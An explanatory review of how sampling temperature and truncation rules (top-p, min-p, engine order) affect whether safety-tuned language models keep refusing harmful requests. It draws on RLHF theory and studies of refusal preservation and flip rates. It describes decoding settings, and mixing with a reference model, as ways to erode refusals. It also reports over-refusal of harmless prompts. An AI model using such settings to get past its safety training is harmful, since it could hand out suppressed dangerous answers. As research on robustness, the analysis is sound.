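# Sampling temperature and refusal: whether flattening a safety-tuned model's output distribution brings back harmful answers

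## Sampling, safety training and refusal

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random a language model's output is. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, which makes a refusal far more likely than a harmful answer but does not make the harmful answer impossible. A user or developer can raise the temperature. This flattens the probabilities, so likely answers become less likely and unlikely ones more likely. The question is whether this brings back the harmful answers that training made unlikely, and how often.

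Flattening the output distribution may bring back the suppressed answer in place of the refusal. On prompts that a model usually answers, though, refusal is the unlikely outcome, so flattening can make refusals more common. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild case of this with Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model from Google. Given 200 prompts that a model ought to refuse, it refused 83.5% when it always took its most probable next word and 85.05% on average at a temperature of 2, a difference of about three prompts.

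### From scores to words

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With z for the logit and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Below 1, the division stretches the gaps between scores and sharpens the distribution; above 1, the gaps shrink and the distribution flattens. As T approaches 0 all the probability gathers on the top-scoring token, and always taking that token is greedy decoding. No temperature changes the order of the tokens, and none brings a probability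 down to exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive.

This is an invented example for the first token of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" open refusals, while "Sure" and "Here" open compliance. The last row stands for all the tokens that would make no sense at that point (a real vocabulary has many more than a thousand of them).

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2, top four tokens only |
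|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5 | 99.7% | 89.3% | 12.2% | 69.4% |
| "Unfortunately" | 2 | 0.25% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| "Here" | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 unrelated tokens, together | −5 each | under 0.001% | 4.1% | 82.4% | removed |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 cuts the probability of "Sorry" from 89% to 12%, but the probability of "Sure" barely rises. Nearly all the lost probability goes to the thousand unrelated tokens, each of which is negligible alone. Flattening by itself therefore mostly produces nonsense, and real models behave the same way. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested the open model Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems with no safeguard against unlikely tokens. It got 29.6% right at T = 0.7, 17.5% at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5.

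The usual safeguard is truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. In the last column of the table, where truncation has removed the nonsense, the two complying openings have a combined probability of 15%, compared with about 2% at T = 1. Truncation makes high temperatures usable by keeping the output coherent. This also raises a safety question, because a suppressed answer can only do harm if the model writes it coherently.

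Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's; they suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about rainbows and gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1. At T = 3 that falls to 34.4%, and after min-p only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%) remain.

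Common software applies temperature before truncation, so the same truncation rule can keep different tokens at different temperatures. In the invented example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the two refusing tokens at T = 1, but at T = 2 it also keeps 879 of the unrelated tokens to reach 90%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes "Sure" and "Here" at T = 1, where the threshold is 4.5%, but keeps both at T = 2, where the threshold is 0.6%. Top-k with k = 4 keeps the same four tokens at every temperature, and only their shares change. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) calls extreme sensitivity to temperature a limitation of all three rules and proposes a rule whose cutoff does not depend on temperature.

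The effect of a given temperature therefore depends heavily on the truncation used with it. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has a default top-p of 0.9 and no other truncation. When Howard and colleagues ran it that way, their detector for broken text flagged 70.5% of answers at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2, and they switched the model to another truncation rule for their experiments. The Gemma 4 models they tested have a default top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64, and still write readable prose at T = 2.

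### Who raises the temperature, and why

People raise the temperature to get more varied output. Greedy decoding tends to produce bland, repetitive text, which is a problem in fiction and other open-ended writing. Variety also helps with questions that have right and wrong answers. Self-consistency, a common technique for reasoning problems, samples many solutions and takes the most common answer, which only helps if the solutions differ.

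Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can set the temperature to any value, but several recent hosted models don't let users change it, and the company chooses the temperature instead. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p, and that OpenAI rejects a temperature sent to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenRouter, another gateway, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is set to "none". These accounts come from intermediaries and users, but they are in a good position to know, since their requests fail if they get the settings wrong. Whether flattening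 the output distribution brings back harmful answers is therefore mainly a question about open-weight models and the hosted models that still let users change the temperature.

### How training makes refusal likely

Safety training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want, and continue training the model so that each token of the desired answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a harmful prompt, the desired answer is a refusal. The training example contains only the refusal, not the answer to avoid, so the harmful answer becomes less probable only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

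Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and from many such choices developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the standard version. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to maximise

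average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. If the reward model scores refusals of harmful requests above compliance, training shifts probability toward refusals. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's abilities and the variety of its answers, and to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. It also keeps the model close to π_ref, which may have given the harmful answer some probability, and the optimum of this objective never reduces that probability to zero.

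Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It works straight from the pairs. Write y₁ for the preferred answer, here the refusal, and y₂ for the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)] )

and it shrinks as the refusal gains on the harmful answer, compared with where the two stood in the reference model. With β at 0.1, say, a hundredfold gain brings the sigmoid only from 0.5 to 0.61, so the loss keeps pushing. But what it pushes on is a ratio. A very lopsided ratio satisfies it nearly as well as an infinite one.

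### Counting refusals

A refusal is an answer that declines to carry out the central request. Under the guidelines that Howard and colleagues gave their annotators, a refusal may be implicit. An attempt at the task counts as a non-refusal even if it includes warnings, and so does a reply that the task is impossible. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used three labels: "refuse", which includes redirection towards safety; "partial", for limited information with caveats; and "comply". The same hedged half-answer can be a non-refusal in one study and "partial" in the other, so their percentages may not be directly comparable.

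Both definitions concern the text that the model writes. Hosted services often add a separate layer of safety checks. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model is generating and can block the output. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes safety classifiers whose interventions reach the developer labelled "refusal". Such a classifier assesses a request or an answer separately from the language model, so flattening the model's distribution changes the answers it classifies but not how it classifies them.

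Larsen measured refusal on 876 harmful requests, pooled from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, after removing near-duplicates. All are plain requests with no adversarial wording. Howard and colleagues used 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, including 1,350 that a model should answer. Without these harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

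Larsen's experiment produced 70,080 answers, too many for people to read, so automated judges label them. The simplest judge checks for stock openings such as "I'm sorry", but it is unreliable at high temperatures because a hotter model refuses in less familiar words. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, refuses under greedy decoding. At T = 2, only 47.3% of its sampled answers began with a known refusal phrase, down from 72.5% at T = 1. Phrase matching would therefore count more than half of the T = 2 answers as non-refusals, but a panel of language models that read the whole answers found coherent non-refusals in 6.2%.

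Even these better judges make mistakes. The panel uses the majority vote of three models. On 50 answers that three of the researchers also labelled by hand, it matched the human majority 45 times, and the humans agreed with one another at about the same rate (82% to 90%, depending on the pair). In all five mismatches, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the humans did not, so any bias is probably towards overcounting refusals, though 50 answers is a small sample. Larsen compared two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). The choice of judge still affected a headline figure. The share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision when only the random seed or the temperature changed was 32% by one judge and 27.3% by the other.

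Broken text also complicates measurement, since it neither refuses nor helps. Howard and colleagues screen for it and count it separately. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, T = 1, and suggests that the answers may have become less coherent. That could be right, but T = 1 is not a very high temperature. In the Qwen2.5-7B data just mentioned, with that model's default truncation, only 0.1% of answers at T = 1 were broken or impossible to label.

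Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. This rate depends on whether a study counts answers or prompts. If a model answers 100 prompts ten times each and gives one harmful answer to each of 20 prompts, 2% of its answers are harmful, but 20% of the prompts received a harmful answer. The rate also depends on how a study defines "harmful", because some studies count anything that is not a refusal.

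A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a harmful answer. It may give a vague overview, a lecture with a few facts in it, or a response to a harmless reading of the request. Howard and colleagues label refusal and harm separately, and they report both for an unusual group of 31 prompts, on which the greedy answer opens as if to help and then declines. Of 310 answers sampled at T = 2 for these prompts, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. The kind of request also matters, because reciting song lyrics and explaining how to build a weapon are both labelled "comply". Larsen's prompts include many for copyrighted text, and these had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%. The label "harmful" records only that a judge found the content objectionable, and a judge that only reads the answer cannot tell whether the instructions in it would work.

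## How flattening moves probability from refusing to complying

Consider two tokens that could open the reply to a harmful request, one beginning a refusal and the other beginning compliance. The softmax divides exp(z/T) for each of them by the same sum over the vocabulary. Dividing one probability by the other cancels that sum and leaves the odds between the two tokens:

p(refuse) / p(comply) = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T) = [exp(z₁ − z₂)]^(1/T)

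Here z₁ is the logit of the refusing token and z₂ is the logit of the complying token. The expression in square brackets is the odds at T = 1, so temperature raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the original odds. The formula does not include the other tokens, so the rule holds whatever else is in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the refusing token's logit is 7 higher than the complying token's. At T = 1, the odds of refusal are e⁷, or about 1,097 to 1, and compliance has a probability of about 0.09%. At T = 2, the odds fall to 33 to 1 and compliance rises to 2.9%. At T = 3, compliance reaches 8.8%. Refusal remains more likely at every temperature because the odds, e^(7/T), are always above 1, so flattening can at most bring the two tokens close to 50:50.

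Raising the temperature increases the probability of rare outcomes by a larger factor. Against a single rival, a token with a 10% chance at T = 1 rises to 25% at T = 2, a factor of 2.5, while a token with a one-in-a-million chance rises to about one in a thousand, a factor of about 1,000. A model that looks extremely safe at T = 1 can therefore look only fairly safe at T = 2. To keep compliance as rare at T = 2 as at T = 1, the model in the example would need a logit gap of 14 instead of 7.

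### Why the nonsense matters

A real vocabulary is far larger, so add 100,000 nonsense tokens to the example, each with a logit 20 below the refusing token's.

| First token | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 85.4% | 18.0% | 0.8% |
| Compliance | 0.09% | 0.80% | 0.54% | 0.08% |
| Nonsense, together | 0.02% | 13.8% | 81.5% | 99.1% |

At T = 2, refusal is still 33 times as likely as compliance, but the nonsense tokens now hold most of the probability. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 multiplies each nonsense token's odds against refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and there are 100,000 such tokens. The probability of compliance peaks at about 0.9%, near T = 1.65.

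This covers only the first token. A harmful answer might take 300, and the model can draw a nonsense token at each step. If every step had the same probabilities as the first, a 300-token text would contain no nonsense tokens 94% of the time at T = 1, 18% of the time at T = 1.2 and practically never at T = 1.5. That somewhat exaggerates the problem, since one stray token need not ruin an answer. But it suggests that, without truncation, a model will usually stop writing coherently as temperature rises before compliance becomes at all likely.

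Min-p truncation can remove compliance at moderate temperatures, but at higher ones it can keep compliance while removing the nonsense. With a fraction of 0.05, min-p keeps a token if its logit gap to the top token, divided by T, is at most ln 20, or about 3. If the software applies temperature first, min-p keeps the complying token, with its gap of 7, only when T is above about 2.3, and the nonsense tokens, with a gap of 20, only when T is above about 6.7. Below 2.3 it removes compliance, so at T = 2 the probability of compliance is zero instead of 2.9%. Between 2.3 and 6.7 the model samples only refusals and compliance, and the share of compliance rises from 5% to 26%.

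All of this depends on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. According to its documentation, vLLM, a common inference engine (the software that runs a model and serves its answers), divides the logits by the temperature, applies min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws the token. llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own computers, departs from this usual order. By default, it truncates first and applies temperature last, according to Debian's manual page for its server, *llama-server*. Its default settings are a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05.

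Mistral AI's developer guide, *Concept Deep Dive*, mentions that the order of these steps affects the final distribution. The effect is drastic in the example. The table applies each rule on its own at T = 3.

| Rule | Temperature first: compliance | Temperature first: nonsense | Truncation first: compliance | Truncation first: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
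| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.08% | 99.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 8.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k gives the same result whether it comes before or after temperature, because temperature never changes which 40 tokens are most likely. The order matters for top-p. If top-p comes after temperature, it keeps about 95,000 nonsense tokens to reach its 95%, and the model produces gibberish. The model is certain to refuse if top-p comes first, because the refusing token already has more than 95% of the probability and is the only one kept.

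With llama.cpp's defaults, raising the temperature can't bring back a suppressed complying token at this step, because a token needs a probability of roughly 5% at T = 1 to survive the truncation. Users can change the order or switch the truncation off, so the defaults are no real barrier to someone who wants a harmful answer. But because engines can differ in how and when they truncate, a temperature of 2 in one is not the same experiment as a temperature of 2 in another.

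### The RLHF optimum, flattened

So far the gap of 7 has simply been an assumption. RLHF gives a way to see where such a gap comes from, because its objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model) has an exact solution. Raheja and Pochhi state it as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where y is an answer, r(y) its reward, and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

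The proof starts by taking logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove the result similarly and describe RLHF as an exponential tilting of the reference model.

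Flattening this solution at temperature T gives, up to a constant,

π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y) / (βT))

The second factor is what training would have produced with a penalty of βT instead of β. To that extent, raising the temperature weakens the training. But it also changes the first factor, so the result is neither the reference model nor a less thoroughly trained version of it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies a more general family of distributions in which the reference model and the reward have separate exponents. Getting the reference model back would require an exponent of 1 on the reference and 0 on the reward, but raising the temperature shrinks both exponents together. At very high temperatures, the model chooses nearly evenly among all possible outputs.

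Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Before RLHF, model A complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, and model B complies with the same request 20% of the time. RLHF reduces both rates to 0.1%. For simplicity, each model has only one possible compliant response and one possible refusal.

| Compliance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% |
| After RLHF | 0.1% | 0.1% |
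| After RLHF, flattened at T = 2 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| After RLHF, penalty β doubled | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| After RLHF, very high T | 50% | 50% |

Flattening has the same effect on both models because it acts only on their trained odds, which are equal. Doubling the penalty, by contrast, halves the reward term and leaves the reference model unchanged, so each model moves part of the way back towards its own starting point.

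Undoing the training in this second way doesn't require retraining, but it does require access to both the trained model and the reference model, so changing the trained model's temperature isn't enough. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) mixes the two models' logits, with a weight of λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference model. This approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ, so λ = 0.5 doubles the penalty and λ = 0 recovers the reference model. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed.

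Temperature does restore the reference model in one special case. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) considers a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. The optimum is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. When β = 1, this squares the reference distribution, and flattening the distribution over whole answers at T = 2 takes the square root and returns the original exactly. This kind of training only sharpens the distribution, making likely answers likelier without changing their order.

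Refusal training cannot have been pure sharpening in model A. Its reference model was four times as likely to comply as to refuse, so sharpening would have made it comply even more often. RLHF made refusal the more likely outcome, and no temperature can undo that, because temperature doesn't change which outcome is more likely. In model B, whose reference model already mostly refused, something close to sharpening could have been enough.

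All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approximates. Raheja and Pochhi point out, for example, that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. A real model may have wider or narrower gaps than the formula predicts, but the rule for flattening those gaps is still exact.

### Whole answers and single tokens

In the formula for the RLHF optimum, y is a whole answer. Sampling software instead flattens the distribution over one token at a time, which can give a very different result from flattening the distribution over whole answers.

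Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999, always in the same words. The remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 1,000 complying answers, so each has a probability of one in a million. These answers all begin with the same token and then diverge. Flattening whole answers at T = 2 means taking the square root of each answer's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the refusal has a weight of √0.999, which is almost 1, and each complying answer has a weight of √0.000001 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 complying answers also have a weight of 1, so compliance rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

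Token-by-token flattening starts with the opening token, where refusing has probability 0.999 and complying has probability 0.001. The square roots are almost 1 and about 0.032, so compliance gets about 3%. The model then chooses among the 1,000 wordings, which are equally likely before and after flattening, so the later steps cannot raise the probability of complying any further.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that applying temperature token by token differs from flattening or sharpening the distribution over whole answers, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. In the whole-answer version, a token's weight is the sum of p^α over all the answers that could follow from it, where p is an answer's probability and α is 1/T. Token-by-token sampling adds up p over those answers first, then raises the total to the power α. The results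 differ because a sum of powers is not generally equal to the power of a sum. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalization, since temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas the whole-answer version rescales once, over complete texts.

Karan and Du studied sharpening, and they give an example with two-letter texts. The text "ab" has a weight of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has none. With α = 2, sharpening whole texts favours "a" as the first letter (0.160 against 0.125), because it leads to the single most likely text. Sharpening letter by letter favours "b" (0.250 against 0.160), because the weights of its two continuations are added before sharpening. If we instead flatten the same example at T = 2, the chance of starting with "b" rises from 56% to 61% when whole texts are flattened, but falls to 53% when single letters are.

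Tomihari and Sato show exactly how large the gap is. Take the odds between two tokens under the whole-answer method and divide them by the odds under the token-by-token method. The result is

exp((1 − α)(H₁ − H₂))

where H₁ and H₂ are the Rényi entropies of order α of what could follow each token, a measure of how widely the continuations are spread. They state the result for sharpening, but the algebra is the same for flattening. In the example with 1,000 complying answers, H₁ is log 1,000, H₂ is zero and α is 0.5, which gives the square root of 1,000, or about 32. That is the whole difference between odds of about 1 to 32 and even odds.

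This matters for refusals because there are many more ways to answer a question than to decline it. That variety raises the probability of compliance wherever it appears if whole answers are flattened, but only at the token where the model chooses between complying and refusing if flattening is done token by token. If the 1,000 complying answers each began with a different token, flattening the opening would also bring compliance to 50%. If they were divided equally among ten opening tokens, compliance would reach 9%. So the number of different ways a model might begin to comply can matter as much as the total probability of compliance. Variety would help refusals in the same way, but the example includes only one refusal.

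Real systems such as vLLM flatten token by token, so anyone who changes the temperature setting is in the 3% case. Flattening over whole answers would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible. For sharpening, Karan and Du avoid this sum with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the two versions are. Tomihari and Sato show that there is no shortcut that takes little compute, because any method that uses only next-token probabilities lacks necessary information about what might follow.

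The conclusion about RLHF still holds at the level of single tokens. The optimal model's probability for a token is the reference model's probability for it, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations from that token. Flattening raises this product to the power 1/T, so it again both weakens the effect of training and distorts the reference model. However, we can no longer simply replace β with βT, because the average is taken before the power.

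### The Kadavath result

An early experiment at Anthropic seems to show a higher temperature undoing an effect of RLHF. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it chooses with a probability of 70% are correct. Their largest language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF, but a version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

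The same temperature worked for all three, as one would expect if RLHF had multiplied the gaps between the answer options' logits by a roughly constant factor. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 70% before RLHF. If training multiplies the logit gap by 2.5, that probability rises to 89%, although the model is no more likely to be right. Dividing the logits by 2.5 brings it back to 70%. Kadavath and colleagues also mention an earlier finding on gender bias, where models trained with RLHF scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that one effect of RLHF is to sharpen the model's existing distribution.

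More recent work supports this in part. *PRISM* (2026) reports that post-trained models concentrate their output on a few familiar kinds of answer, and attributes the loss of variety to both training and decoding. Karan and Du found that sampling from a sharpened base model, with no further training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on several reasoning tests and sometimes beat it. But these tests cover mathematics, coding and science, where the base model can often already find the right answer. Tomihari and Sato say the role of reinforcement learning in reasoning is still debated.

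The calibration result from Kadavath and colleagues does not show that T = 2.5 also brings back harmful answers. They described their test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that temperature cannot repair. They also used temperature to correct the probabilities of a few fixed options, not to generate long answers to harmful requests. With fixed options, probability cannot move to nonsense tokens, and a single letter can hardly become incoherent. Good calibration also does not show that the original distribution has returned, since two well-calibrated models can give different answers.

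The more basic problem is that a model can be far too confident in a decision without being close to changing it. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six open-weight models whether to flag content as unsafe, and all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature for each model cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, because Hu took whichever option had the higher probability. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports the same for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Neither of the two models' answers changed, though higher temperatures improved the calibration of Gemma-31B and made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was better calibrated to begin with.

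In sampling, by contrast, a flattened distribution produces the less likely option more often. How often depends on the size of the gap between the options, and a calibration test on multiple-choice questions does not measure the gap between refusing and complying. Hu's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and would have done so at any fitted temperature. A version with further training in reasoning flagged only 16.5%.

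## What happens to refusals when temperature is raised

Calibration tests don't measure how firmly a model refuses. To measure this, researchers give a model harmful requests, sample its answers at several temperatures and count the refusals. Much of this work responds to a 2023 attack study by Huang and colleagues. According to Howard and colleagues, Huang's team substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from open models just by varying the decoding settings.

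A greedy answer and an answer sampled at T = 2 can differ for two reasons. First, sampling is random, so a model with a 3% probability of complying at T = 1 will comply about three times in 100, whereas greedy decoding would refuse every time. Second, raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution, which increases that 3%. Comparing only greedy decoding and T = 2 would not separate the two effects.

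### How many refusals survive

Howard and colleagues sampled at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, which lets them separate the effects. They first ran seven open models on all 2,650 prompts with greedy decoding. For each model, they took the prompts it refused (between 1,107 and 1,313) and sampled ten answers of up to 128 tokens to each prompt at each temperature. Their main measure, greedy-refusal preservation, is the share of those sampled answers that are still coherent refusals.

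On average across the three prompt collections, the seven models preserved 96.8% of their refusals at T = 1, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2. Sampling from the models' unmodified probabilities (T = 1) therefore lost 3.2% of refusals, and raising the temperature to T = 2 lost another 4.9 percentage points.

The table combines the three collections for each model. Its last two columns show the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

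| Model | Refusals preserved, T = 1 | Refusals preserved, T = 2 | Non-refusal in ten answers, T = 1 | Non-refusal in ten answers, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 90.9% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.1% | 93.7% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.5% | 87.0% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.7% | 95.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
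| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Every model lost more refusals at T = 2 than at T = 1, but the share of losses caused by flattening varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost no refusals at T = 1, and flattening caused about five-sixths of its losses at T = 2. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than half of the losses at T = 2 had already occurred at T = 1. Larger models did not clearly keep more refusals, and the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the fewest.

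Truncation may explain some of the differences. Six of the models ran with their recommended settings, which include a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B and 0.95 for the other four. Suppose a refusing token has a logit 4 higher than its only rival, a complying token. At T = 1, the complying token has a probability of 1.8%, and both top-p settings exclude it. At T = 2, its probability rises to 11.9%, leaving the refusing token with 88.1%. A top-p of 0.8 still excludes the complying token, but a top-p of 0.95 now includes it.

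The three Qwen models fit this explanation. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the two with tighter truncation lost another 3 to 4 points, and the one with looser truncation lost 10. But the three Gemma models all had the same truncation, and their further losses ranged from 2 to 7.5 points, so other differences between models must also matter.

Some of the refusals lost at higher temperatures were mistakes. Between 8% and 17% of the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding were harmless, and it should have answered them. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 harmful prompts and 88 harmless ones.

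| Qwen2.5-7B | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost on harmful prompts | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Refusals lost on harmless prompts | about 19% | about 29% |

When the temperature was raised, mistaken refusals were about four times as likely as correct ones to turn into answers. This is reassuring because it suggests that flattening the distribution mainly affects prompts near the boundary of what the model will answer.

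The losses are also concentrated in a minority of prompts. On the harmful prompts, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance, 47% of them would produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. Among all the refused prompts, including the harmless ones, 25% did.

When a model stops refusing, its answer may still be harmless, so the number of lost refusals is better read as an upper limit on the harm. Howard and colleagues also checked whether flattening the output distribution makes harmless answers harmful. On prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at T = 2 were harmful.

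### Temperatures up to 1

Several other studies test only temperatures of 1 or below. They compare greedy decoding with sampling from the model's own distribution (T = 1) or a sharper one (T < 1), so they measure the effect of random sampling, not of flattening the distribution.

Larsen tested four open models at T = 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature and no truncation. A prompt flips at a given temperature if its five answers do not all receive the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply"). The table shows the share of the 876 harmful prompts that flipped.

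| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

About half of the average rise occurs between T = 0 and T = 0.3. The distribution is still very sharp at T = 0.3, where odds of 10 to 1 between two tokens at T = 1 become about 2,150 to 1. Many of these flips must therefore come from prompts on which refusing and complying were nearly tied.

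Many of the flips are also mild. Over all 20 answers to a prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9%. It falls to 17.8% if "partial" counts as compliance. If "partial" counts as refusal, it falls to 11.4%, which is the share of prompts on which a model complied fully in some answers but not in others.

Stability varied widely with the kind of request. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 about hacking, 20% of 30 about misinformation and none of 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that instability is greatest where the limits of harm are ambiguous. This seems right, because whether a model may recite a few lines of a song is much less settled than whether it should encourage self-harm.

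Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so these category figures need some caution. The percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts in those categories alone, but the paper's highest total for any one model is 125 (14.3% of 876). That mismatch is too small to explain the contrast between copyright and self-harm. The zero for self-harm is less certain because it is based on only 15 prompts. If one self-harm prompt in ten were unstable, a sample of 15 would contain no unstable prompts about a fifth of the time.

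Compliance was lowest at T = 1 and did not rise along with the flips. Without truncation, some answers sampled at higher temperatures may have been too incoherent to count as compliance, and others may have moved from "comply" to "partial".

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and varied quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations. Higher temperatures made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, with a flip rate of 53.0% in the worst case at T = 1, but the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

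Prasad and Pal found that compression and temperature generally did not amplify each other. Compression to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where compression raised attack success from 18.5% to 36.0%, a much clearer effect than temperature had.

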